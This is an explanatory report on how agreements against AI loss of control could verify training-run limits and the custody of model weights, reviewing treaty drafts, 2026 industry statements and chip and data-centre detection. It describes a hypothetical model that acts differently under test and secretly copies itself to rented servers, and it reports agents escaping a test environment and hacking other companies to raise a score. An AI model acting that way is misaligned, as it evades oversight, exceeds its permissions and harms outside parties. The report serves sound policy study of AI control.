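# Verifying Frontier Training Runs and Model Weights in Agreements Against Loss of Control

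## Training runs, weights and the loss of control

Loss of control occurs when AI systems act outside human control and people cannot regain it. Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have proposed international agreements to prevent it, usually together with other dangers of advanced AI. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed these proposals and found that most regulate models by the amount of computation used to train them. The strictest would ban the largest training runs. Governments that do not trust each other would then have to check what happens inside one another's data centres.

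Definitions of loss of control differ mainly on whether it must be permanent. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, reserves the term for cases where regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers any loss of the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The treaty drafts mostly address lasting loss of control.

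Suppose a company uses its best model to design and train the next one, and that one to train a third. Today's models occasionally behave in ways their developers did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. In Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe how such rare faults could compound from one generation to the next, becoming more frequent and less understood. After several generations, the company in this example has a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test. The company gives it accounts with a cloud provider so that it can run experiments. The model copies itself to servers it has rented under other names and conceals the transfer. When the staff notice and switch off the original, the copies keep running, and nobody knows where they are.

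Loss of control has not happened. According to Bengio and colleagues, it would require a system with the capabilities to undermine control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. In February 2026 they judged that current systems showed early signs of the capabilities, but well below the level needed. In one laboratory study a model had copied what the researchers presented as its own code and weights to new servers. However, models could not reliably get past the identity checks required for a cloud account, and agents lost track of long tasks. Part of that assessment is already out of date. According to Anthropic, METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI can complete, measured Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model at 16 hours or more. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports that in July 2026 both Anthropic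 and OpenAI disclosed that their models had acted on their own beyond the task set. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies put more time into safeguards.

Experts' estimates of the likelihood differ by orders of magnitude. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The 1,321 who answered that question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) restates these figures. A minority with very high estimates raised the mean above the median. An earlier study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together 22 forecasters and domain experts who already disagreed.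 The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a more recent expert panel, from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. These figures also include misuse and accidents, so the share due to loss of control is unknown.

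Experiments do not settle the matter either. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. Their overall verdict was "weakly plausible", which grades the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. Most of the studies pointed towards the risk, but none did so in a setting close enough to real use to count as strong evidence, and all of them covered models available up to mid-2025. The case for an agreement therefore rests less on a high probability of loss of control than on its being irreversible.

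### How a frontier model is made

Producing a model begins with graphics processing units and similar chips, which do very many calculations in parallel. Nvidia's H100 has become the common standard of comparison, so analysts express the capacity of other chips in H100-equivalents. Developers, or the cloud companies they rent from, install the chips in a data centre with the power, cooling and fast network needed for thousands of them to work on a single model.

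Pre-training comes next. The model is a network of simple processing units, and each connection between two units has a strength, called its weight. Developers feed the network huge amounts of text, images and other data. Each time its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A training run is a computation that changes a model's weights to make it perform better, and pre-training is the first, broad training run. According to Bengio and colleagues, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Along the way, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. The developer can resume the run from a checkpoint after a failure, and someone else could continue it from there just as well.

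The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, the number of floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps, it takes. The total is the number of chips, times the operations each can do per second, times the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice, times the duration. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second. Ten thousand of them at half speed do 5 × 10^18 a second and reach 10^25 in about 23 days. The EU's AI Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as carrying systemic risk. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24.

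Post-training further changes the weights produced by pre-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from selected examples of the work it is meant to do. In reinforcement learning, it tries tasks, and a scoring process rewards good attempts, such as code that passes its tests. Developers may also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a cheap technique called distillation. Post-training used to be the minor part of training, but Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from this stage and from extra computation when models are used. An inspector who watched only for pre-training would therefore miss a growing share of what makes models better.

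A frontier training run produces hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers, called weights. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so thirteen of them can hold the whole model.

Deployment is the stage where people use a trained model. Inference is running the model without changing its weights. Most companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests, while some publish the weights for anyone to download. A company may also keep a model for internal work. Developers continue to fine-tune models after release to correct and update them.

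An agreement adds two roles to this sequence: the prover, whose compliance is in question, and the verifier, who checks it. In a treaty between the United States and China, each country would have both roles. Anthropic's essay argues that the verifier's task is hard because training runs "are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and use general-purpose inputs, and that whoever secretly continues while others stop could inherit the lead.

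### Why an agreement would centre on runs and weights

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that has long warned of extinction from AI, has made the fullest statement of the argument. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains MIRI's draft treaty, which would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

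Scher and colleagues conclude that governments have to limit the training run itself, and set the limit well below the scale at which danger is likely. This is because a modern model's abilities and goals emerge from the automated process that sets its weights, and no one can reliably predict at what scale of training a dangerous ability will appear. Developers can test for such an ability only once a model exists, and by then the model may already be dangerous.

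The second part concerns the weights that the run produces. A laboratory that hands over a set of weights may still have any number of copies, whereas a state that hands over its enriched uranium no longer has it. Anyone with a copy can run the model without repeating the weeks of computation that produced it. For weights, a verifier therefore has to determine where every copy is and who can use it, rather than whether a training run took place at a site with a great many chips.

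Scher and colleagues argue that if a model can do catastrophic harm through inference alone, governments must control "both inference and training", and that controlling inference would require more invasive measures than the draft contains. The draft mostly leaves people free to keep using existing models. It also allows clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 of chips in 2025) outside monitored facilities. By the arithmetic above, such a cluster can hold a trillion-weight model. These allowances do little harm while no existing model is dangerous, but once one is, a single leaked copy could run on unmonitored chips.

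Weights matter for another reason when the danger is loss of control, because the model itself may copy the file. This is why switching off the original was useless in the scenario above. If an outsider steals the weights, other governments can at least threaten or bargain with a human who has something to lose.

All of this holds only while nobody has trained a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues thought their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025, but warned that progress in capabilities could weaken it. Models have advanced a good deal since then. If a laboratory already holds weights that would be dangerous in the wrong setting, a limit on new runs comes too late for that model, and custody of the existing weights becomes the more urgent part of the agreement.

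Drafters of an agreement against misuse, where a person uses a working model to build a weapon or break into a network, would look first at deployment and access: who may use the model, which requests it refuses, and whether the developer publishes the weights. Anthropic's recent measures are of this type. Veiga reports that the company blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks and surveillance, and tightened the limits on biological research in its latest models. These measures assume that the company operating the model controls it, which is false in a loss of control.

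An agreement against racing, meant to keep one state from pulling far ahead of another, would focus first on total computing power. A country's stock of chips determines how many models it can train and how many copies it can run. The balance between the two states' stocks would matter more than a single run over some limit. In practice, this aim overlaps with preventing loss of control, and Scher and colleagues expect some governments to support a halt for reasons unrelated to misalignment.

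### Better algorithms and models that do research

The main objection to a fixed FLOP limit on training runs is that better algorithms reach the same capability with less computation, so the limit allows stronger models each year. Scher and colleagues accept this, and their draft restricts some AI research as well as training, a step they call controversial and normally a bad idea.

A newer form of the objection concerns finished models that do the research themselves. Anthropic gives each new model the same exercise, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another experiment, the company had agents work on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weak model can supervise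 a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent a week on the problem and closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. However, humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

Models have improved more slowly at judging what to work on. Anthropic's researchers took 129 moments when a colleague had gone down a wrong path and asked models for the next step. The best model's suggestion beat the human's 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, where the human's choice had been good, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Clark, a co-founder of the company, still puts the chance that a model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 above 60%, as reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But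 Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology wrote of a "hype train", and Scientific American noted that Anthropic called for the option of a pause days after it had filed for a stock market listing. The speed-up figures are hard to dismiss as marketing, because each model was given the same exercise, but they measure only one well-defined part of research.

A cap on large runs would leave nearly all of this work lawful, because it consists of inference and small experiments. The cap would still catch some of the results, because most discoveries about training yield a stronger model only through a new run, which a verifier who monitors runs can detect if it is large enough. It would not catch improvements in how a model is used. More computation per answer, or better software for planning and using tools, can make a model more capable without changing its weights. Giving an existing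 model wider permissions can do the same, and Bengio and colleagues count permissions among the factors that determine how severe a loss of control would be.

Some people in the industry define the problem as wider than training runs. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to pace "automated AI development". To check a limit on automated AI development, a verifier would need to know what the finished models in a data centre are working on, as well as whether anyone is training a new one.

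## What the pause and training-limit proposals would forbid

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable. They also wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly, but the laboratories carried on training.

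Those terms would have been hard to verify. Nobody knows how powerful a model is until it exists, and OpenAI had not published how much computation GPT-4 took, so an inspector in a data centre could not have told a forbidden run from a permitted one. Verification needs something an inspector can find, count or measure without taking the developer's word, such as a quantity of FLOP, a cluster of chips or a copy of the weights. Some of the later proposals specify something of this kind and others do not.

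In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) objects to the letter on different grounds, arguing that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively. Amodei compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

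### Where drafters set the threshold

Most later drafters replaced "more powerful than GPT-4" with a threshold in FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues list thresholds of 10^21 FLOP from Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, 10^23 from Tolga Bilge, 10^24 from Robert Trager and colleagues, and 10^25 from the campaign group PauseAI. Sixteen H100 chips running at half speed would pass the lowest of these in under a day and the highest in about 20 years. National rules have mostly been looser than the international proposals. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and a California bill that the governor vetoed would have used the same threshold.

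The proposals also use compute thresholds for different purposes. Some use them only to mark where regulation begins. Bilge would allow training above 10^23 FLOP only in a joint international laboratory, and would forbid everyone, including the laboratory, from training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Miotti and Wasil propose a similar laboratory for runs above 10^24 FLOP. Researchers also disagree about which computation should count toward a threshold. Some would count only pre-training, while others would add post-training and even the computation a model uses once it is deployed.

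### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues define the forbidden activity in the most detail. Under their draft, governments would ban every training run above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance and wait for approval, while smaller runs would need no permission. Some developers had already exceeded the upper limit, including China's DeepSeek, whose V3 model took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low to leave a margin for better algorithms.

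The definitions close several loopholes. Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large automated searches that update weights count as training runs, though writing better prompts does not. Chips run faster when they use less precise numbers, so the draft counts the operations performed or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, and a developer gains nothing by switching formats. Any further training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training, so nobody could resume an old pre-training run from a checkpoint and use the higher pre-training limit. The verifier would not have to prove intent, because the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

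For a run in the middle band, the developer gives the training code, an estimate of the total FLOP, and supervised access to the training data to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would administer the agreement. Inspectors representing the United States and China must then be on site and approve the run in writing, and either country's inspectors can refuse. They check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. An unfamiliar algorithm in the code would also be evidence that someone had carried out forbidden research. Inspectors may not carry storage devices or data away. The agency may monitor the run, demand checkpoints, including the finished model, and order a halt if it sees worrying abilities or behaviour. It may also exempt work it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even above 10^24 FLOP.

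A different version of the same article appears on the website of the 2025 book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In that version, a single international agency reviews the runs, and the developer may go ahead if the agency has not replied within 30 days, though the agency can extend this period as often as it likes. The agency keeps what it learns confidential unless it finds a violation. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a run cannot go ahead without explicit approval, and the agency shares its information on declared runs with the US and Chinese governments. That arrangement suits two governments that trust neither each other nor an international agency, but it also gives each a veto over the other's lawful research and a close look at its training code. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their proposal.

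The rules on chips are meant to make the training cap enforceable. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on one task. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the threshold. Each country would have 120 days to find and declare its clusters, would update the register every 90 days, and would give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Owners would keep their chips, though the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger data centre and use it remotely. Inspectors would use methods ranging from cameras to re-execution to check what the declared chips are doing. Where no method gives enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

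Scher and colleagues chose the figure of 16 H100s based on how long a cluster that size would take to do dangerous training. They calculate that it would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Few individuals own that many H100s, and smaller clusters are very hard to find.

#### Why released weights get a cap on further training

By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Anyone who has downloaded such a model can run it on a few chips, so a ban on its use would be nearly impossible to enforce. Training it substantially further takes many chips or a long time, which gives chip monitors something to detect. Scher and colleagues would therefore let people keep using the old models but cap their post-training at 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new models.

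The proposal's own assumptions suggest that this cap is the weaker of the two. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s would need two years to train a forbidden new model, but only about 73 days to pass 10^23 FLOP. Training takes several times as much memory as inference, so the cluster could post-train smaller released models but not the largest ones. The articles on definitions and training also contain no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. Someone could do many runs just under 10^22 FLOP, each lawful and unreported, and end up with a model that has had far more post-training than the cap allows.

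The draft contains much less on unreleased weights. Each country has to register its chips by type, number and location, but the articles on training and chips don't require a matching register of weights. The agency can ask for checkpoints, but this creates more copies that it has to protect. If a dangerous model already exists, the draft provides little for the custody of its weights beyond general monitoring of what declared chips run.

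The restrictions would stay until alignment research had a years-long record of success. If a government broke the rules, the United States and China would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt its AI projects by other means.

### Oversight above a threshold

Scholefield and colleagues reviewed existing proposals to develop their own, a conditional treaty that would let large-scale development continue under supervision. Developers whose models pass a compute threshold would have to undergo audits of the model, the company's information security and its governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. The security audit is the one relevant to weights, which are a prime target for theft.

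An inspector can check whether a run has passed the threshold, but the decision that follows depends on the auditors' judgement, and the tools for that judgement are poor. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that tests cannot currently certify a model as safe, and Scholefield and colleagues describe model testing as an immature science in which small changes to a prompt can alter the result. The researcher Luca Righetti argues that a model that cannot do a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that can do it is not necessarily dangerous in the world. A government that wanted to stop a run would then have to argue about what a test result means. Miotti and Wasil would put the burden on developers to provide positive evidence of safety.

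The conditional treaty would demand less of governments than MIRI's halt, and it is easier to imagine them signing it. Its weakness against loss of control is that auditors examine a model that already exists and may behave differently when it recognises a test. MIRI's draft would prohibit training that model.

### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year story in which the United States makes good decisions and every other country behaves as it plausibly would. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the plan, the United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that each side's auditors could inspect. The forecasters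 estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. How long it would take to produce something dangerous with the remaining 1.5% is disputed.

Plan A sets a limit that rises over time, while the limit in MIRI's draft is fixed. From the early 2030s, companies would train stronger models inside the monitored sites, up to a capability ceiling that both countries would raise together at the same rate. Everyone in the world could use the resulting models. In the mid-2030s, the two governments would stop raising the ceiling at the level of the best human experts and spend about ten years using those models to work on alignment. Inspectors can count chips and sites, but verifying the ceiling is harder because they would have to measure what a model can do. The 2023 letter fell short on the same point.

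The plan restricts model weights more than the other proposals do. Network links out of each data centre would be so slow that sending a model's weights through them would take decades, and guards would search people at the door for storage devices. These measures would stop both foreign spies and a model trying to copy itself from getting the weights out. They work only for weights that have never left a secured site, so they would not cover models that people have already downloaded.

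A few weeks later, members of the same group described four options the United States could pursue alone, in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They regard these as promising for an international agreement too. In the first, the government would require companies to spend all their computing on inference for outside customers. This would rule out training, so it amounts to inference-only verification. They see it as a stopgap until auditors have measures in place that would let training resume.

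Their second option would require a company to reserve at least 70% of its computing for outside customers and 25% for safety research, and to publish all the code and results from the safety research. That would leave at most 5% for secret training and research. Auditors would not need to decide which experiments count as safety work, because publication would remove most of the reason to use that share for commercial advantage. The third option would forbid companies from using a model for AI research until about nine months after its training finished. In the fourth, independent assessors would estimate each company's contribution to existential risk, and the government would set a maximum, for example 1% a month. Lifland and colleagues like the fourth option best in principle, but concede that it depends on subjective judgement and would be the easiest for a malicious or incompetent government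 to abuse.

Auditors with access to a company's records could check the first three options fairly directly by comparing dates or shares of computing. An agreement between rival states would require more, because the records might be false. Training verification is meant to solve this problem.

### The statements of 2026

In June 2026, the companies that train frontier models began to say publicly that they might need to slow down. In *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June, Anthropic said it expected to slow or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same "in a verifiable manner". It thought that pausing alone would do little besides change who was in front. The company acknowledged that a credible pause would have to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but it specified none of these and named no inspector. Anthropic has therefore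 offered to join an agreement that someone else has yet to write, and it also undertook to research the systems that such an agreement would need.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a security test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. He later said the industry might have to pace development so that society could prepare.

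*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter asking for tools to pace automated AI development, came out a week after the disclosure. Willison (2026) reported that it had 1,324 signatories by 2 August, including Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Both companies endorsed it, as Mowshowitz noted with some hope in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, said the signatories wanted tools for slowing down if that ever became necessary. They did not ask anyone to stop training. The letter sets no limit that a government could break, but the tools it requests would give later agreements better means of checking compliance.

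In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in early September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further and called on the laboratories to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework immediately.

On 12 September, Amodei made his own call for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models, adding that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access much like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government support to do this because some forms of coordination raise legal problems. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without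 waiting for others.

Amodei calls the embedded evaluators the key to making any pacing commitment verifiable. They would see more than an outside inspector could, because their task includes examining the training process as well as the finished model. But they can confirm only the commitments a company has made, and in September there was no number for them to check. A Chinese verifier would also have to decide whether to trust evaluators whom an American company had let in.

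The November plan is more definite. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements for US legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent fully automated self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This resembles the nine-month rule of Lifland and colleagues. An evaluator with access to the company's logs could check whether it had waited, but someone would have to decide which models count as much stronger. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

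Governments had committed to less. During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in a footnote. Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and the Chinese account referred to keeping AI under human control. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. The governments could use the hotline to report a loss of control once it had begun. Neither has publicly accepted limits on training runs,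 inspections or a duty to account for weights.

| Proposal | What it would forbid | Reporting and checking | Weights | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4, for six months | No inspector named | No terms | Nothing measurable |
| Scholefield and colleagues, 2025 | Large-scale development without oversight | Audits, overseen by AI safety institutes | Covered by security audits | Whether a run passes the threshold; the rest is judgement |
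| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Runs above 10^24 FLOP; post-training above 10^23 | Reports above 10^22; approval by US and Chinese inspectors | Checkpoints on request; use of released models stays legal | FLOP, clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, training code |
| Plan A, July 2026 | Training above a shared, rising ceiling | US and Chinese auditors in licensed sites | Sealed inside the sites | Chips and sites; the ceiling only through tests |
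| Anthropic, June 2026 | Nothing until others also stop | Left open | No terms | Nothing yet |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing; asks for tools | Left open | No terms | Nothing yet |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Progress faster than an unstated limit | Embedded evaluators | Not among the three steps | Commitments made by the company |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Fully automated self-improvement | Risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators | Not among the five elements | Dates on which a model finished training and began research work |
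| US-China talks, September and November 2026 | Nothing | Hotline for incidents | No terms | Nothing |

### Who gains from a pause

Critics of the company statements have mostly attacked the motives behind them. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had sought a stock market listing days before its June offer, reportedly at a valuation close to $1 trillion. The technology analyst Rob Enderle, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), saw the June essay as strategic marketing, though he accepted that the productivity gains it reported were probably real. He also doubted that anyone could enforce a pause, because computing scattered around the world is harder to track than nuclear facilities.

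Karpf (2026) makes a sharper version of the charge against the September call in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but objects that Amodei's company is winning that race, has described a $30 trillion market as it prepares to sell shares, and now offers a plan for regulating the whole industry. A leader gains from a general slowdown because its rivals lose the chance to overtake it. Karpf is willing to assume that the concern is sincere, but asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

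Regulatory capture is the related charge that an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it, usually at the expense of smaller competitors. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had used the phrase for the November plan. Large companies can afford risk assessments and resident evaluators more easily than new ones can. But two of Amodei's terms would be odd choices for a company trying to shape regulation in its own favor. He would let states pass stricter laws than the federal one, and he would leave companies liable for harm they cause even if they had obeyed every rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports both terms, although he severely criticizes the company on other grounds.

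Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic asks for too little. Amodei's strategy depends on a leading company drawing the others towards better safety practices, but Mowshowitz argues that staying in the lead also draws them into a faster race towards superintelligence. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, quit the industry days before the September essay and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. The same article reports that Altman and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei, while Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger.

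These suspicions matter most when a proposal has no terms that can be checked. Anthropic's June offer places no burden on the company until somebody builds a verification system, so a reader who doubts its sincerity has only that suspicion to rely on. The company's decision to admit evaluators is better evidence of sincerity, because it accepted a burden that its rivals had not yet taken on. If a proposal sets a numerical cap, readers can ask directly whom the cap would hurt.

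MIRI sells no models, and its cap would stop Anthropic and OpenAI from training new frontier systems. But those companies could keep selling models they had trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP before the agreement, which would give them an advantage over newcomers, who could not lawfully use as much compute. Among states, by contrast, the leader would lose its advantage. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its lead, and the contributor who summarised Plan A thinks China might sign because an enforced tie is better than losing. The governments with the most to lose from a limit are therefore likely to suspect the motives of whoever proposes it, even if the checks are sound.

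Another objection is that an authoritarian government could use the powers needed to enforce MIRI's draft for other purposes. These powers include monitoring data centres, tracking researchers and restricting what they may study. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but answer that if the race continues, between one and ten people could end up controlling the most powerful technology in existence, with little public oversight. They suggest shared international control and narrow legal limits on the new authorities. Neither safeguard would do much for a researcher whose own government does the monitoring.

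## What outsiders can detect of a training run or a set of weights

An agreement between rival governments would start from what each can already see of the other, which is likely to include large data centres but not the computation inside them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* argues that computing power is a promising thing to verify, partly because large-scale AI development needs so much hardware that outsiders can detect it. Anthropic's remark that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos is consistent with this, because it is about the computation rather than the chips and data centres. A missile treaty limits silos themselves, so a photograph of an undeclared silo is evidence of a violation, but a data centre can be legal, and a photograph of it does not show whether its chips are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden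 model.

Other states can track much of the hardware, infer a little about what it is used for, and learn almost nothing about the resulting weights. But they can lose track of chips after the chips are sold, and insiders sometimes reveal work that satellites could not detect.

In arms control, national technical means are the methods a state can use to watch another without its permission. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, 2024) list five for AI: remote sensing from satellites and aircraft, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. They think these methods could plausibly find large AI infrastructure, but would be weak against violations in software and against a state that tries hard to hide. They also list three methods that need the suspected state's consent, which are inspections of data centres, chip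 factories and AI developers, and two that need chips modified to report their location or any forbidden use. Nvidia has sold graphics chips that detect mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, but the AI chips already in circulation lack built-in mechanisms of this kind.

### Chips, from the factory to the buyer

Manufacturing is the easiest stage to watch, because so few companies can make AI chips. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs the vast majority of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and most AI chips come from a TSMC process that probably only two or three plants support. ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three other companies dominate the fast memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that a state could not currently build a secret factory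 for frontier chips, because the plant would be too large and complex. Inspectors with access to a known factory could estimate its maximum output from its floor area and number of lithography machines.

China is a partial exception because it is developing its own supply chain. Chips that a country makes and uses at home do not appear in customs data, so foreign governments would have to estimate their number another way.

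Outsiders depend on paperwork to track chips after they leave the factory. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for surges in imports to regions with no declared site that would explain them, and requiring banks to flag unusually large purchases. To avoid detection, a determined buyer could use shell companies or collect older chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller known owners and unknown ones. Investigators could probably trace much of the 4.5 million too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

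Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't establish where they are or who uses them. The Board points out that a developer can rent computing in another country, which defeats a check based on tracing shipments. A chip is therefore hardest to follow between the factory and the data centre, and becomes visible again only when it is grouped with thousands of others.

### Buildings, power and heat

Scher and colleagues estimate that sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably find sites with about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. These are judgements by people who want such an agreement to work, but they admit that the 16-chip limit they propose would be challenging to enforce.

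Koopmanschap and Barten attribute the drop below 10,000 chips to cooling. Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, which has to leave the building. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs arrays of cooling towers or large chiller plants, although it fits in roughly 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so an array of them beside a small building looks odd. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred chips fit inside a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units outside.

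The 10-megawatt threshold is based on a single analysis, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program for recognising data centres. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are too few to show where detection fails, and an intelligence agency may have better tools than a researcher working with public data.

#### What public researchers have found

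Epoch AI's public database of AI data centres shows how much people can learn without secret sources. Epoch's researchers look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation close together. After the press reported Amazon data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county, noticed a large area of cleared land, and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Local permits often provide the remaining details, because diesel generators pollute the air and their owners have to register them.

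The researchers can also estimate a site's size from its cooling equipment. On one building at Google's site in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, about 80% of the estimates of the power available to computing equipment should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying equipment can produce much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centre can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside.

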